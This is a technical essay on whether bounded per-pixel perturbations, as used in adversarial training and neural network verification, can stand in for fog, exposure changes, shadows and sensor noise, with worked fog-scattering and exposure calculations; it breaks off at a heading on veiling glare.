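# Bounded Per-Pixel Perturbations as a Model of Fog, Glare and Sensor Noise

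## What is a per-pixel bound, and why would it stand for weather and noise?

A neural network that classifies images can switch to a wrong answer when the image changes only slightly. Researchers who study this weakness often use a per-pixel bound, which limits how far each pixel value may change. Within that limit, they either prove that the network's answer stays the same or search for a change that overturns it. Much of this work is meant for cars, aircraft and other machines that operate outdoors, where images also change without an attacker. These changes, called corruptions, include the effects of fog, low sun, shadow and sensor noise. Researchers disagree about whether results for bounded pixel changes also hold for corruptions. Some use the bound as a stand-in for noise and lighting, while others deny that it can model them at all.

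### Two ways to bound a pixel

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. In the usual eight-bit format, 0 is black and 255 is white. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, which makes one grey level a step of about 0.004. An image with h rows and w columns is then a list of h × w numbers between 0 and 1, as in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and the bound applies to each of them.

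An absolute bound lets each pixel change by at most the same amount, ε. If x is the original image and x′ the changed one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. The largest of these differences is the L-infinity distance between the two images, and the set of all images within distance ε of x is called the ball around x, although it is shaped like a cube. Robey (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels, as standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the thesis uses 0.3, or about 76 grey levels.

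A relative bound limits each pixel's change to a fixed fraction ρ of its original value, so |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ρxᵢ. With ρ = 0.1, each pixel may rise or fall by up to 10 percent. In a three-pixel image with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the largest allowed changes are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.08, whereas an absolute bound would allow the same change for all three.

| Original value | Absolute bound, ε = 0.05 | Relative bound, ρ = 0.1 |
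|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

The two bounds allow the same change to the middle pixel but different changes to the dark and bright ones. A faint veil of light that adds 0.04 everywhere gives (0.14, 0.54, 0.84), which satisfies the absolute bound but breaks the relative one because the dark pixel rises by 40 percent. A longer exposure that multiplies every value by 1.1 gives (0.11, 0.55, 0.88), which satisfies the relative bound but breaks the absolute one because the bright pixel rises by 0.08. A relative bound also allows no change to a pixel that is exactly black, however large ρ is. Since no pixel value exceeds 1, every image within a relative bound of ρ also lies in the ball with ε = ρ, so a proof for that ball also covers the relative set, but not vice versa.

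Under either bound, each pixel can change independently. For the absolute case, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* describes the set as every image in which any subset of the pixels grows brighter or darker by up to the limit. With three pixels, that set is a cube with eight corners, and with a 32 × 32 grayscale image it has 2¹⁰²⁴ corners. Uniform brightening moves along a single diagonal of that shape, and nearly everything else in it is a speckled pattern that a change in lighting or cloud cover would not produce.

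### Where the ball came from, and what people prove about it

The ball came out of research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. Robey illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical but that a network can classify differently, because someone has computed a tiny change to each pixel. In that research, ε is kept small so that the change stays invisible, and the choice has nothing to do with weather. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, trace the ball's use in verification to the same source and report that the field often calls these perturbations "white noise". The label is slightly misleading because white noise is ordinarily random, while the ball contains every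 pattern under the limit, including those an attacker would have to compute.

A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image in the set around x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes the condition for a network f as argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x) for all x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, where argmax picks the class with the highest score. The condition is local because it covers only one image and the set around it, so each image needs its own proof.

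A verifier is a program that attempts that proof. If it succeeds, the result is a certificate for one image and one perturbation set. For example, a toy classifier might compute s = x₃ − x₂ − x₁ on the three-pixel image and answer "lamp" when s is positive. On the original image, s = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. Within the absolute bound of 0.05, the worst case darkens the third pixel and brightens the other two, which gives (0.15, 0.55, 0.75) and s = 0.05. The lowest score is still positive, so the certificate holds for the whole ball. With ε = 0.07, the worst case is (0.17, 0.57, 0.73), where s = −0.01, so the verifier has found an adversarial example.

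We can't read off the worst corner for a real network this way, because each layer applies a nonlinear function to the previous layer's output. Many verifiers therefore compute lower and upper limits layer by layer. These limits are looser than the true ones, and the error accumulates across layers. Brückner and Lomuscio list three possible results: safe, unsafe (with a concrete counterexample) and undecided. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, but an incomplete one may stop at "undecided", which is not evidence that the network fails.

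Adversarial training also uses this set. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training first searches the set around each image for the change that makes the error largest, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. In symbols, it minimises over the weights w the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y; w), where ℓ measures the error, x is the image, y is its correct label and δ ranges over the allowed changes. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* credits this formulation to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The method yields no certificate, because the search can miss the worst change. One network that Robey trained this way classified 83.7 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 44.4 percent after a strong attack had altered them within 8/255.

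### From small pixel changes to fog and glare

The argument that carries these results over to weather and noise has four steps.

1. Fog, glare and sensor noise act on an image by changing pixel intensities.
2. The changes are small: no pixel moves by more than ε, or by more than a fraction ρ of its own value.
3. The corrupted image therefore lies in the bounded set around the clean image.
4. A proof for the whole set therefore covers the corrupted image.

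This form of the argument is reconstructed from pieces in published work. The relative version for grayscale images does not seem to have been published as an argument about weather. In that version, weather makes each pixel at most about 10 percent brighter or darker, so the goal is to prove robustness to changes of that size.

The nearest early statement is in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016). It starts from scratches and changes of camera angle or lighting that would not change a human's answer, then defines safety as an unchanged classification within a small neighbourhood of the original image. That move is step 2, and a human's unchanged answer does not justify it, because people recognise a car at dusk even though almost every pixel differs from the picture at noon. The connection is more direct for sensor noise. *On the Extreme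 Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* gives noisy sensors as a reason why local robustness matters in real tasks. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) calls the ball "noise" and attributes noise to the sensor, its electronics and the operating conditions.

Relative limits appear in the literature, but for other purposes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits the change to a pixel to a constant times its intensity times a measure of how much its neighbourhood varies, so a pixel that matches its neighbours along a row or a column cannot change at all. This limit is meant to hide the attack from the eye. Ducoffe's *Robustness Verification* (2024), a set of slides on surrogate models (networks that replace a slower calculation), marks the input region as 5%|X|, apparently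 plus or minus 5 percent of the input, but those inputs are not pixels. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a robustness test of driving models, is closer to the weather argument. It multiplies the intensity of the whole image by 0.4 or by 1.6 to imitate a tunnel entrance or direct sun glare. A relative bound contains both images only if ρ is at least 0.6. The test models fog and sensor noise with separate formulas, so it uses proportional change only for exposure and glare.

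Steps 3 and 4 are logically valid. If the corrupted image satisfies the bound, it belongs to the set, so whatever is true of every member is true of it. The argument therefore depends on whether steps 1 and 2 hold.

Step 1 is well supported for fog and glare, at least as researchers simulate them. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) produces glare by adding a bright spot with soft edges to the image, and fog by mixing each pixel with a whitish mask. In both cases, a pixel's new value depends on its old value and its position. Motion blur in the same paper instead replaces each pixel with the average of 15 to 34 pixels in its row. On a looser reading, step 1 is true of any change to pixel intensities, even replacing a photograph of a street with one of a cat, so it establishes nothing without step 2.

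In step 2, "small" could mean small to the eye, small in area, or small at every pixel. An image is in the ball only if the change is small at every pixel. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one small bright dot beside it. Anyone would still read a 7, but the dot has gone from black to white, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. The simulated glare is a harsher case. Its formula adds between 255 and 382 grey levels at the centre of the spot and caps the result at 255, so every pixel there turns white, and a black pixel changes by the full range. This depends on the severity the experimenters chose, and milder settings exist. Still, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, hold that haze, blur and contrast changes are typically not small by such measures.

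Fog and sensor noise normally alter every pixel and colour channel, which supports using the ball to model them. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* calls the ball a "quite unrealistic perturbation model" because the attacker has to alter every pixel and channel, which an attacker with a sticker cannot do. This objection doesn't apply when the ball models corruption, though the size of the changes remains in doubt.

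### Coverage, tightness and predictive value

People who call the bound realistic or unrealistic can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

Coverage means that the set contains the images that the corruption produces, and the four-step argument needs only this. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) says more generally that robustness in a ball is only as good as the ball's coverage of all the images that people would regard as the same. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which deals with camera motion, says that norm bounds and simple geometric transformations together "cover only a narrow subset" of what can happen when a camera forms an image.

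A larger ε covers more corruptions, but it also makes robustness harder to certify. If the network assigns two images to different classes and no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them lies in both balls. That image can have only one label, so at least one of the two original images cannot have a certificate. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform mid-grey image, so all images with a certificate must share a single label. A ball of that size covers every corruption that moves pixels by up to half the scale, but no useful classifier can be robust in it.

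A set is tight if it contains little besides the images that the corruption produces. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* compares an original image with a brightened copy and with a copy that has random noise added, and reports L-infinity distances of 17.16 and 16.02 (evidently in grey levels). Any L-infinity ball around the original that contains the brightened copy therefore also contains the noisy one, along with every other perturbation of that amplitude. Someone who uses such a ball to prove a property for brightness changes alone has to prove it for all of these other images too.

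A box of pixel intervals can contain the motion-blurred versions of an image, although Brückner and Lomuscio write that per-pixel bounds cannot model motion blur because each new value depends on neighbouring pixels. In a 2022 method they describe, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed let each pixel range from the lowest to the highest value in its neighbourhood. An average of the neighbours always falls in that range, so the box contains every blur of the given size. But it also lets pixels vary independently, which they never do in a real blur, and the resulting set is enormous. Even for the smallest neighbourhood, 3 × 3 pixels, the verifier could certify 30 percent of images at best and none at worst, on small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certificates for such a loose set are still valid, but fewer images can be certified, and counterexamples are hard to interpret because they may be images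 that no camera would ever record.

The ball has predictive value if networks that are robust within it also tend to be robust to the corruption, even where the corrupted images lie outside it. Adversarial training might, for instance, teach a network to ignore faint texture and rely on large shapes, which might survive fog. The ball would then be useful for choosing or training networks even though the four-step argument fails. But the training might also help with fine-grained noise and do harm in fog. Geometry can't determine which happens, so many networks have to be tested on both bounded perturbations and the corruption. Even a strong correlation between the two results would not prove anything about a particular foggy image.

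When a corrupted image falls outside the certified ball, the certificate doesn't establish whether the network classifies it correctly. The toy classifier had a certificate for ε = 0.05. A veil of light that adds 0.1 to each of its three pixels gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.9), which is well outside the ball, but s = 0.1 and the answer is still "lamp". This image is also farther from the original than the adversarial example at ε = 0.07, which did change the answer, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. The exposure factors from *Lost in Fog* produce even larger changes. Multiplying by 0.4 gives (0.04, 0.2, 0.32) and moves the bright pixel by 0.48, almost ten times the certified allowance, yet s = 0.08 and the answer is the same. It is also the same after multiplying by 1.6, with the third pixel cut off at 1. A critic who shows that fog pushes images out of the ball has refuted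 the claim that the certificate covers fog, but has to run the network on foggy images to show that it fails on them.

### Robey's objection

Robey's thesis rejects the bound as a model of weather, in a chapter that first appeared in 2020 as a preprint with Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. Robey lists changes in lighting, weather and background colour, along with rotation and scaling, and writes that these variations "cannot be modeled by the norm-bounded perturbations" that adversarial training uses. The chapter illustrates this with a traffic sign on a sunny day and the same sign in a snowstorm. Robey proposes replacing x + δ, where δ is small, with a function G(x, δ) that takes a clean image and a setting such as the amount of snow, and returns the image under those conditions. When nobody can write the function down, a second network learns it from data. Robey names weather as such a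 case, but fog is an exception, since *Lost in Fog* uses a scattering formula from physics.

Taken literally, the statement about modelling is also too strong. Any two images of the same size differ by some δ, and on the 0 to 1 scale no entry of δ exceeds 1, so every snowstorm is a bounded perturbation if the bound is large enough. Robey can fairly claim that the bounds in actual use are too small to cover natural variation, and that a bound large enough to cover it would admit so many other perturbations that neither training nor proof could handle them. The caption to the illustration makes the weaker claim that natural variation "often" breaks such limits. A thin haze or a slightly long exposure may stay within them, depending on how many grey levels it shifts the pixels.

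Robey also claims in the same chapter that training within a norm bound does not give similar levels of robustness to natural changes. This claim concerns predictive value, so it can only be tested by experiments on trained networks, not by measuring pixels. Training could give similar robustness to snow even if every snowy image lay far outside the ball, and it could fail to do so even if some lay inside, because adversarial training comes without a guarantee.

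## How much does fog change the pixels?

Step 2 of the four-step argument is that the corruption changes no pixel by more than a small amount. For fog, this can be checked with arithmetic, because a short formula gives the size of each pixel's change using the clear image, the distance to each object and the thickness of the fog.

### Light lost and light added

Fog takes light away from a pixel and adds other light to it. The loss occurs because droplets scatter some of the light that travels from an object to the camera. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the share that gets through falls exponentially with distance:

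t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres, β is the fog density (per metre), and t is the transmission. If a pixel has the value J in clear weather, J·t of that value remains in fog.

The added light, or airlight, is daylight that the droplets scatter into the camera. A slice of fog s metres away and ds metres thick scatters βA·ds towards the camera, and a fraction exp(−βs) of that arrives. Summing the slices between camera and object gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), or A(1 − t). The constant A is the brightness of the horizon, the value a pixel would take if the fog went on for ever. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to measurement, notes that most of the airlight comes from rather close to the observer. When visibility is 1,000 metres, half of the total comes from the nearest 230 metres.

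The foggy pixel is the sum of the two parts:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

This is the atmospheric scattering model. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used it to add fog to clear street photographs. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (Duong, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for photographs of building sites.

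Subtracting J from both sides gives the size of the change:

|I − J| = (1 − t)·|A − J|

The first factor grows with distance, and the second is largest for pixels whose value is far from the airlight. By day the airlight is bright, so distant dark pixels change most. Pixels brighter than the airlight become darker, and pixels equal to it don't change. Subtracting A from I gives I − A = t·(J − A), so an object's contrast with the horizon shrinks by the factor t. The meteorologist Koschmieder published this relation in 1924, and the model is often named after him. It requires the same illumination along the whole line of sight.

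### From visibility to grey levels

Weather reports give visibility instead of β. The standard measure, the meteorological optical range V, is the length of air that cuts a beam of light to 5 percent of its strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives βV = ln 20, so β ≈ 3.0/V. The 5 percent is a convention that assumes an observer can just recognise a black object when its contrast with the horizon has fallen to 0.05. Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) found that this threshold agrees well with the visibilities that meteorologists report. Automatic sensors measure the optical range itself. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes this range as usually close to, but not the same as, visibility judged by contrast.

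Meteorologists use the word "fog" only for droplets that reduce visibility to less than 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a β of at least about 0.003 per metre. WMO's *Fog compared with Mist* calls anything thinner "mist".

Take a dark pixel, J = 0.1, that shows a tree trunk 50 metres away, with an airlight of A = 0.8. (That airlight lies within the range that Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, measured in daytime fog.) At a visibility of 1,000 metres, βd is 0.15 and t is 0.861. The new value is 0.1 × 0.861 + 0.8 × 0.139 = 0.197. The pixel has moved by 0.097, or 25 grey levels out of 255, and the common bound of 8/255 allows 8. Thicker fog moves it much further:

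| Visibility | β per metre | t at 50 m | Change at 50 m, in grey levels | Distance at which the change reaches 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 0.86 | 25 | 15 m |
| 600 m | 0.005 | 0.78 | 39 | 9 m |
| 300 m | 0.010 | 0.61 | 70 | 4.6 m |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 0.47 | 94 | 3.1 m |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.22 | 139 | 1.5 m |

These visibilities are ordinary in fog research. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simulates visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, which a Chinese national standard classes as heavy, thick and dense fog respectively. The "light" fog of Duong and colleagues runs from 750 to 1,000 metres, and even at 1,000 metres it moves the example pixel by about three times the common bound.

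The last column comes from running the formula backwards. The change stays within 8/255 as long as 1 − t is at most 0.0314/0.7 = 0.045, which means that βd is at most 0.046. The dark object therefore has to be closer than about 1.5 percent of the visibility, or 15 metres when the visibility is 1,000 metres. For an object at 50 metres, the visibility has to be more than 3.3 kilometres, which is mist or haze. If even one pixel changes by more than 8/255, the whole image is outside the ball.

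The figure of 25 grey levels depends on the airlight and on the conventional 5 percent contrast threshold. *FogGuard* (Gharatappeh, Neshatfar and colleagues, 2024) simulates fog with an airlight of 0.5, which reduces the change to 14 levels. WMO lists proposed contrast thresholds from 0.0077 to 0.2. For the same reported visibility, a threshold of 0.0077 would give 39 levels and 0.2 would give 14. The change falls just inside the bound, at 7.9 levels, only when an airlight of 0.5 is combined with a threshold of 0.2, and then only in the thinnest fog.

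A larger ε would cover thicker fog. With ε = 0.3, which Robey's thesis uses for handwritten digits, the example pixel stays within the bound until visibility drops to about 270 metres. At a visibility of 120 metres, the change reaches 0.5, the size at which no useful classifier can be robust. The change also grows with the object's distance. At a distance equal to the visibility, t is 0.05 by definition, so an equally dark object there changes by 170 grey levels in any fog. To cover a street view out to that distance, ε would have to be about 0.67.

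Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, used this formula to add fog to whole images of street scenes. For each scene, they looked for the foggy version closest to the original that changed the answer of Inception, an image classifier. They measured closeness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this ratio is 20·log₁₀(1/r), where r is the root-mean-square change across the pixels. Over 62 scenes, the ratio ran from 8.59 to 21.35, which converts to root-mean-square changes of 95 down to 22 grey levels. The largest change in an image can't be smaller than the root-mean-square change, so all 62 foggy images that changed the network's answer lie well outside the 8/255 ball. The listed images use only four settings for the fog's thickness, though, so thinner fog might have changed some of the answers too.

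### Why a percentage fits fog even worse

A relative bound of 10 percent lets the dark pixel move by 0.01. In the thinnest fog it moves by 0.097, or 97 percent of its value. The table shows what the same fog does to other pixels at 50 metres:

| Clear value J | Foggy value | Change in grey levels | Change relative to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | +25 | +97 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | +11 | +8 percent |
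| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 1.0 | 0.972 | −7 | −3 percent |

The relative change is (1 − t)·|A/J − 1|, and for a dark pixel A/J is large. A relative bound therefore allows the smallest changes in dark pixels, which fog changes most. It suits brighter pixels better. In this example, every pixel above about 0.47 stays within 10 percent, and the mid-grey one satisfies the relative bound while breaking 8/255. But street photographs also contain shadows, tyres and dark windows. A pixel with J = 0.1 stays within 10 percent only for the first 5 metres when visibility is 1,000 metres, and at 50 metres only if visibility exceeds about 10 kilometres. An exactly black pixel breaks a relative bound in any fog.

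Raising ρ to 0.97 would cover the dark pixel, but it would also allow a mid-grey pixel to take nearly any value from black to white. The weather argument therefore fails for ordinary fog if it assumes that every pixel gets at most 10 percent brighter or darker, because 10 percent is too small by a factor of ten for a pixel that is not unusually dark.

### A curve inside a cube

Enlarging the ball until it contains the fog gives coverage but very little tightness. Once the clear image, the distances and the airlight are fixed, only the fog's thickness, β, can vary. As β rises from zero, the image moves along a single curve from the clear picture to a uniform grey of value A. If the airlight can vary too, the curve widens into a surface with two parameters. Ozdag and colleagues generate their fog with these two settings, on top of a map of distances. A tinted airlight needs a value for each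 colour channel, which makes four parameters. The ball, by contrast, has as many dimensions as the image has pixels. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) used a road camera, driven through real fog near Edinburgh, whose images are 1,920 × 580 pixels. A ball around one of them has about 1.1 million dimensions, or three times as many in colour.

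On a curve, the value of one pixel determines all the others, whereas in a ball it places no restriction on them. *Deep Variational Bayesian Modeling of Haze Degradation Process* (Im, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the inverse of the model as −βd = log((I − A)/(J − A)). If the example pixel has the value 0.197, then βd is 0.15, and with d = 50 metres, β is 0.003 per metre. This β determines every other pixel in the picture.

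The toy classifier from the previous section shows how a ball that contains every fogged image can produce a counterexample that fog can't. The classifier computes s = x₃ − x₂ − x₁ on the image (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) and answers "lamp" when s is positive. Suppose the first pixel shows something 50 metres away and the other two show something 100 metres away, with the airlight still at 0.8. At a visibility of 1,000 metres the image becomes (0.197, 0.578, 0.8), and s falls from 0.2 to 0.025. Thicker fog always lowers s, because it raises the first two pixels and leaves the third unchanged. This one calculation therefore proves that the answer is "lamp" for every visibility of 1,000 metres or more. The answer changes at about 860 metres. The smallest ball that contains the same fog has ε = 0.097. Its worst corner gives s = 0.2 − 3 × 0.097 = −0.09, so a verifier would report a counterexample. In that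 counterexample the third pixel is darker, which this fog can't cause. Visibility is the only variable in this fog model, and Paterson and colleagues likewise use a single variable to encode a uniform haze for a verifier.

If the distances are unknown, each pixel may have its own transmission, and the possible images fill a box with one dimension per pixel. The box is still smaller than the ball, because each pixel can move only towards the airlight and not past it, but the proof can still fail. If we know only that everything in the toy scene lies within 100 metres, the first pixel may rise to 0.281 while the second rises to 0.578, and s drops to −0.06. Good distance maps are hard to get. Sakaridis and colleagues started from stereo pictures whose distance estimates had large holes and severe errors, and they had to fix these before adding fog.

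A set this tight may not be available for other weather, such as snow, for which Robey expects no simple formula. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) takes a more general approach that needs no formula. It replaces the added perturbation δ with any function φ of the image, requiring only that a person would still give the same answer for the task, such as the same steering angle. Fog can still be written as an added perturbation, with δ = (1 − t)(A − x). Unlike an arbitrary perturbation in the ball, this δ is a fixed function of the scene and the weather, and a bound on its size discards that information.

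### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes an even fog in uniform daylight and applies to the light before the camera processes it. Real fog departs from these assumptions in several ways, which can raise or lower the result.

**Uneven fog.** The structure of fog varies a great deal in time and space, according to the WMO, so Ding and colleagues assume that fog is uniform only within the small region around the car that they map at any moment. In uneven fog, t depends on the average density along each line of sight, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The example pixel stays within 8/255 if the average density between it and the camera is below 0.0009 per metre, less than a third of the density of the thinnest fog. A gap in the fog could achieve that for one pixel, but the image stays in the ball only if the same happens for every dark pixel beyond a few metres. Uneven fog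 weakens the dimension argument more, because describing the patches takes extra parameters. Mohamed and Huang report that some simulators generate the patches with smooth random patterns, and neighbouring pixels still change together.

**Light that scatters more than once.** The model counts all scattered light as lost to its pixel, but fog droplets mostly scatter light forwards. Xie and colleagues set g, the average cosine of the scattering angle, to 0.87, where 1 would mean straight ahead. Some of the scattered light still reaches the camera, slightly off course, and lands on neighbouring pixels as blur or glow. A pixel's new value then depends on its surroundings as well as on its own old value. The model also ignores light that the scene reflects into the fog. A large dark wall sends little light into the fog in front of it, so the airlight there is weaker than A and the wall's pixels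 change less than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on the scene. To bring the example pixel back within 8 grey levels, the reduction would have to be two thirds of the predicted change at a visibility of 1,000 metres, and more than 90 percent of it at 200 metres.

A single airlight value for the whole image is generally valid only by day, because at night street lamps and headlights each light up the fog around them. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, therefore adds up the scattered light from every source. The visibility figure is also harder to interpret at night, because the distance at which a lamp can be seen depends on its strength and on other lights nearby. Dark areas away from lamps can stay within the bound. On an unlit road the airlight might be 0.05 and a dark hedge 0.02, and then even the thickest fog changes the hedge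 by less than 8 levels. Beside a headlight beam the fog glows, and dark pixels there can change as much as they do by day. One such pixel is enough to break the bound, so a foggy night image stays in the ball only if it contains no strong light.

**Sensor noise.** Xie and colleagues also found that, after they stretched the contrast of real photographs, noise was more visible in denser fog. This noise moves the foggy image slightly off the curve, so a set meant to contain real fog needs some margin around it.

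**Encoded pixel values.** The model describes radiance, the physical amount of light. Cameras store compressed values, and radiance is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to a power γ greater than 1. Ding and colleagues point out that nearly all work on fog applies the formula directly to the stored values. They avoided this by calibrating their camera with an optical power meter, and they show that skipping calibration biases the estimate of β. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), which analyzes photographs of a display taken through artificial fog, uses the model only as motivation because its camera response and the brightness of its fog were uncalibrated.

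The correction makes matters worse for the pixel bound. The encoding brightens dark tones, so mixing scene light with airlight before encoding gives a stored value at least as high as mixing them afterwards. Any pixel darker than the airlight therefore moves at least as far as in the simple calculation. With γ = 2.2, a common convention, the stored values 0.1 and 0.8 correspond to radiances of 0.006 and 0.612. At a visibility of 1,000 metres and a distance of 50 metres, the mixture has a radiance of 0.091, which the camera stores as 0.336. The pixel moves by 60 grey levels instead of 25. It leaves the 8/255 ball after about 3 metres instead of 15, and stays inside at 50 metres only if visibility is at least about 17 kilometres.

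## How much do exposure, shadow and glare change the pixels?

Fog violates a relative bound because it adds light to dark pixels. But a change of exposure multiplies the light at every pixel by the same factor, which is the kind of change a relative bound describes. Exposure is therefore the most favorable case for the idea that "10 percent brighter or darker" can represent outdoor conditions.

### Exposure

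Suppose that k times as much light reaches the sensor, because the sun comes out or the shutter stays open longer. The camera stores roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so a stored value J becomes

J′ = (k · J^2.2)^(1/2.2) = k^(1/2.2) · J

All the stored values still change by a common factor, but a smaller one than k. Photographers measure exposure in stops, and *Measuring the impact of flare light on Dynamic Range* (Koren, 2018) defines one stop as a factor of two in light. One extra stop therefore multiplies the stored values by 2^(1/2.2) ≈ 1.37.

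A relative bound of 10 percent allows k to rise to 1.1^2.2 = 1.23 or fall to 0.9^2.2 = 0.79, about a third of a stop either way. The absolute bound of 8/255 is stricter for bright pixels. A pixel at 0.8 exceeds it after an eighth of a stop, while a pixel at 0.1 stays within it for almost a whole stop. Bright pixels therefore exceed the bound first, whereas in daytime fog the dark ones usually do.

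These figures assume a pure power law. Koren's company Imatest, which makes camera-testing software, warns that most cameras flatten the highlights and treat deep shadows unpredictably. Koren measured an exponent of 0.208, instead of 1/2.2 = 0.45, in an image from a security camera that compresses its tones. With an exponent of 0.208, the 10 percent bound allows an exposure change of two thirds of a stop. On unencoded sensor data, it allows only a seventh of a stop.

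Even in this best case, the relative set contains far more than changes of exposure. The toy classifier labels the image (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) "lamp" because s = x₃ − x₂ − x₁ is positive. Within a relative bound ρ, the lowest value of s is 0.2 − 1.4ρ, so a verifier can certify the label up to ρ = 0.14, or 0.42 of a stop. But a change of exposure multiplies all three values by the same factor, so s stays positive however dark the image becomes, apart from rounding. In brighter images, the label changes only at 1.6 stops of overexposure, because the third value is capped at 1 while the other two keep rising.

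### Dusk and tunnels

Outdoor light changes by many stops. *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation* (Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2016) reports that sunlight can reach 100,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface. *Mesopic Illumination in Natural Environments* (Pereyra, Lanca and colleagues, 2026) reports that evening light at three places in and around Buenos Aires took 25 to 30 minutes to fall from 40 lux to 0.1. The drop from full sun to 40 lux is 11 stops, which would take a stored value of 204 down to 6 if the exposure stayed fixed. The drop from 40 to 0.1 lux is almost nine more stops, an average of about one every three minutes. At that rate, a camera with a fixed exposure would exceed the 10 percent bound in about a minute. Spitschan and colleagues also found relatively more short-wavelength light as the sun sank, so the red and blue channels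 don't darken by quite the same factor.

Driving into a tunnel causes a similar change within seconds. *The Impact of LED Color Rendering on the Dark Adaptation*, a laboratory study of tunnel entrances, gives a luminance of more than 10,000 candelas per square metre for a sunlit road surface and 40 to 140 for the entrance zone. At a fixed exposure, that drop of at least six to eight stops would divide the stored values by 7 to 12.

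Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so the pixels show only the part of a change in light that the adjustment hasn't yet removed. At dusk the light takes minutes to fall by one stop, and the camera can keep up until it reaches its limits of exposure time and amplification. It has much less time at a tunnel exit. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) simulates a camera that drives out of a construction tunnel into a sunlit yard at 4.25 metres per second, with an automatic exposure that lags with a time constant of half a second. At 4.3 seconds, 35 percent of the pixels are at their maximum, and the exposure recovers only after the exit, at around 4.7 seconds. If the error in stops decays exponentially with this time constant, a sudden jump of six to eight stops takes about 1.5 seconds to shrink to a third of a stop. At the simulated 30 frames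 per second, about 45 frames in a row would break the 10 percent bound.

The effect of a sudden lighting change depends on its direction. *JOCA* (2025), which optimises camera hardware and exposure control together, switches its simulated scenes abruptly between day and night. A controller that relied only on the previous frame's brightness often produced saturated images when the scene went from dark to bright. After a switch from bright to dark, every method performed about as well as it did in constant darkness.

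Automatic exposure can also change an object's pixels when the light on the object stays the same. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) describes how a camera that measures the entire scene often chooses a short exposure to avoid overexposing a bright sky, which makes cars in shadow harder to see. The value of a pixel on the car therefore depends on how much sky is in the picture.

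### Shadow

A shadow changes the exposure in one part of the image. For *Improving filter recommendations*, researchers mounted a light sensor on the front of a pair of glasses. The median reading was 10,700 lux with the wearer's back to the sun and 370 lux in the shade, a factor of 29. In *Spatial Comparisons*, McCann and Rizzi describe a scene in which a black square in the sun received 30 times as much light as a white card in shadow, yet both sent the same amount to the camera.

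A shadow that cuts the light by a factor of 30, or nearly five stops, lowers a pixel from 0.5 to 0.107. This is a change of 100 grey levels, or 79 percent. A shadow stays within the 10 percent bound only if it removes at most 21 percent of the light, so this one is far outside it.

Even a faint shadow adds an edge to the image. Suppose a stretch of road has the value 0.5 everywhere and a shadow lowers half of it to 0.45. This creates an edge of 13 grey levels. A lower exposure could have moved the whole road to 0.45 without adding an edge. Many image networks respond strongly to differences between neighbouring pixels, so the two changes can affect them differently even though both change pixels by at most 0.05.

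A faint shadow's edge doesn't take the image outside the bound, because each pixel can vary independently. The relative set therefore contains faint shadows of every shape and position. A certificate for that set covers all of them, which a certificate for exposure changes alone would not do. A tighter set would need parameters for the shadow's outline as well as its darkness.

### Veiling glare

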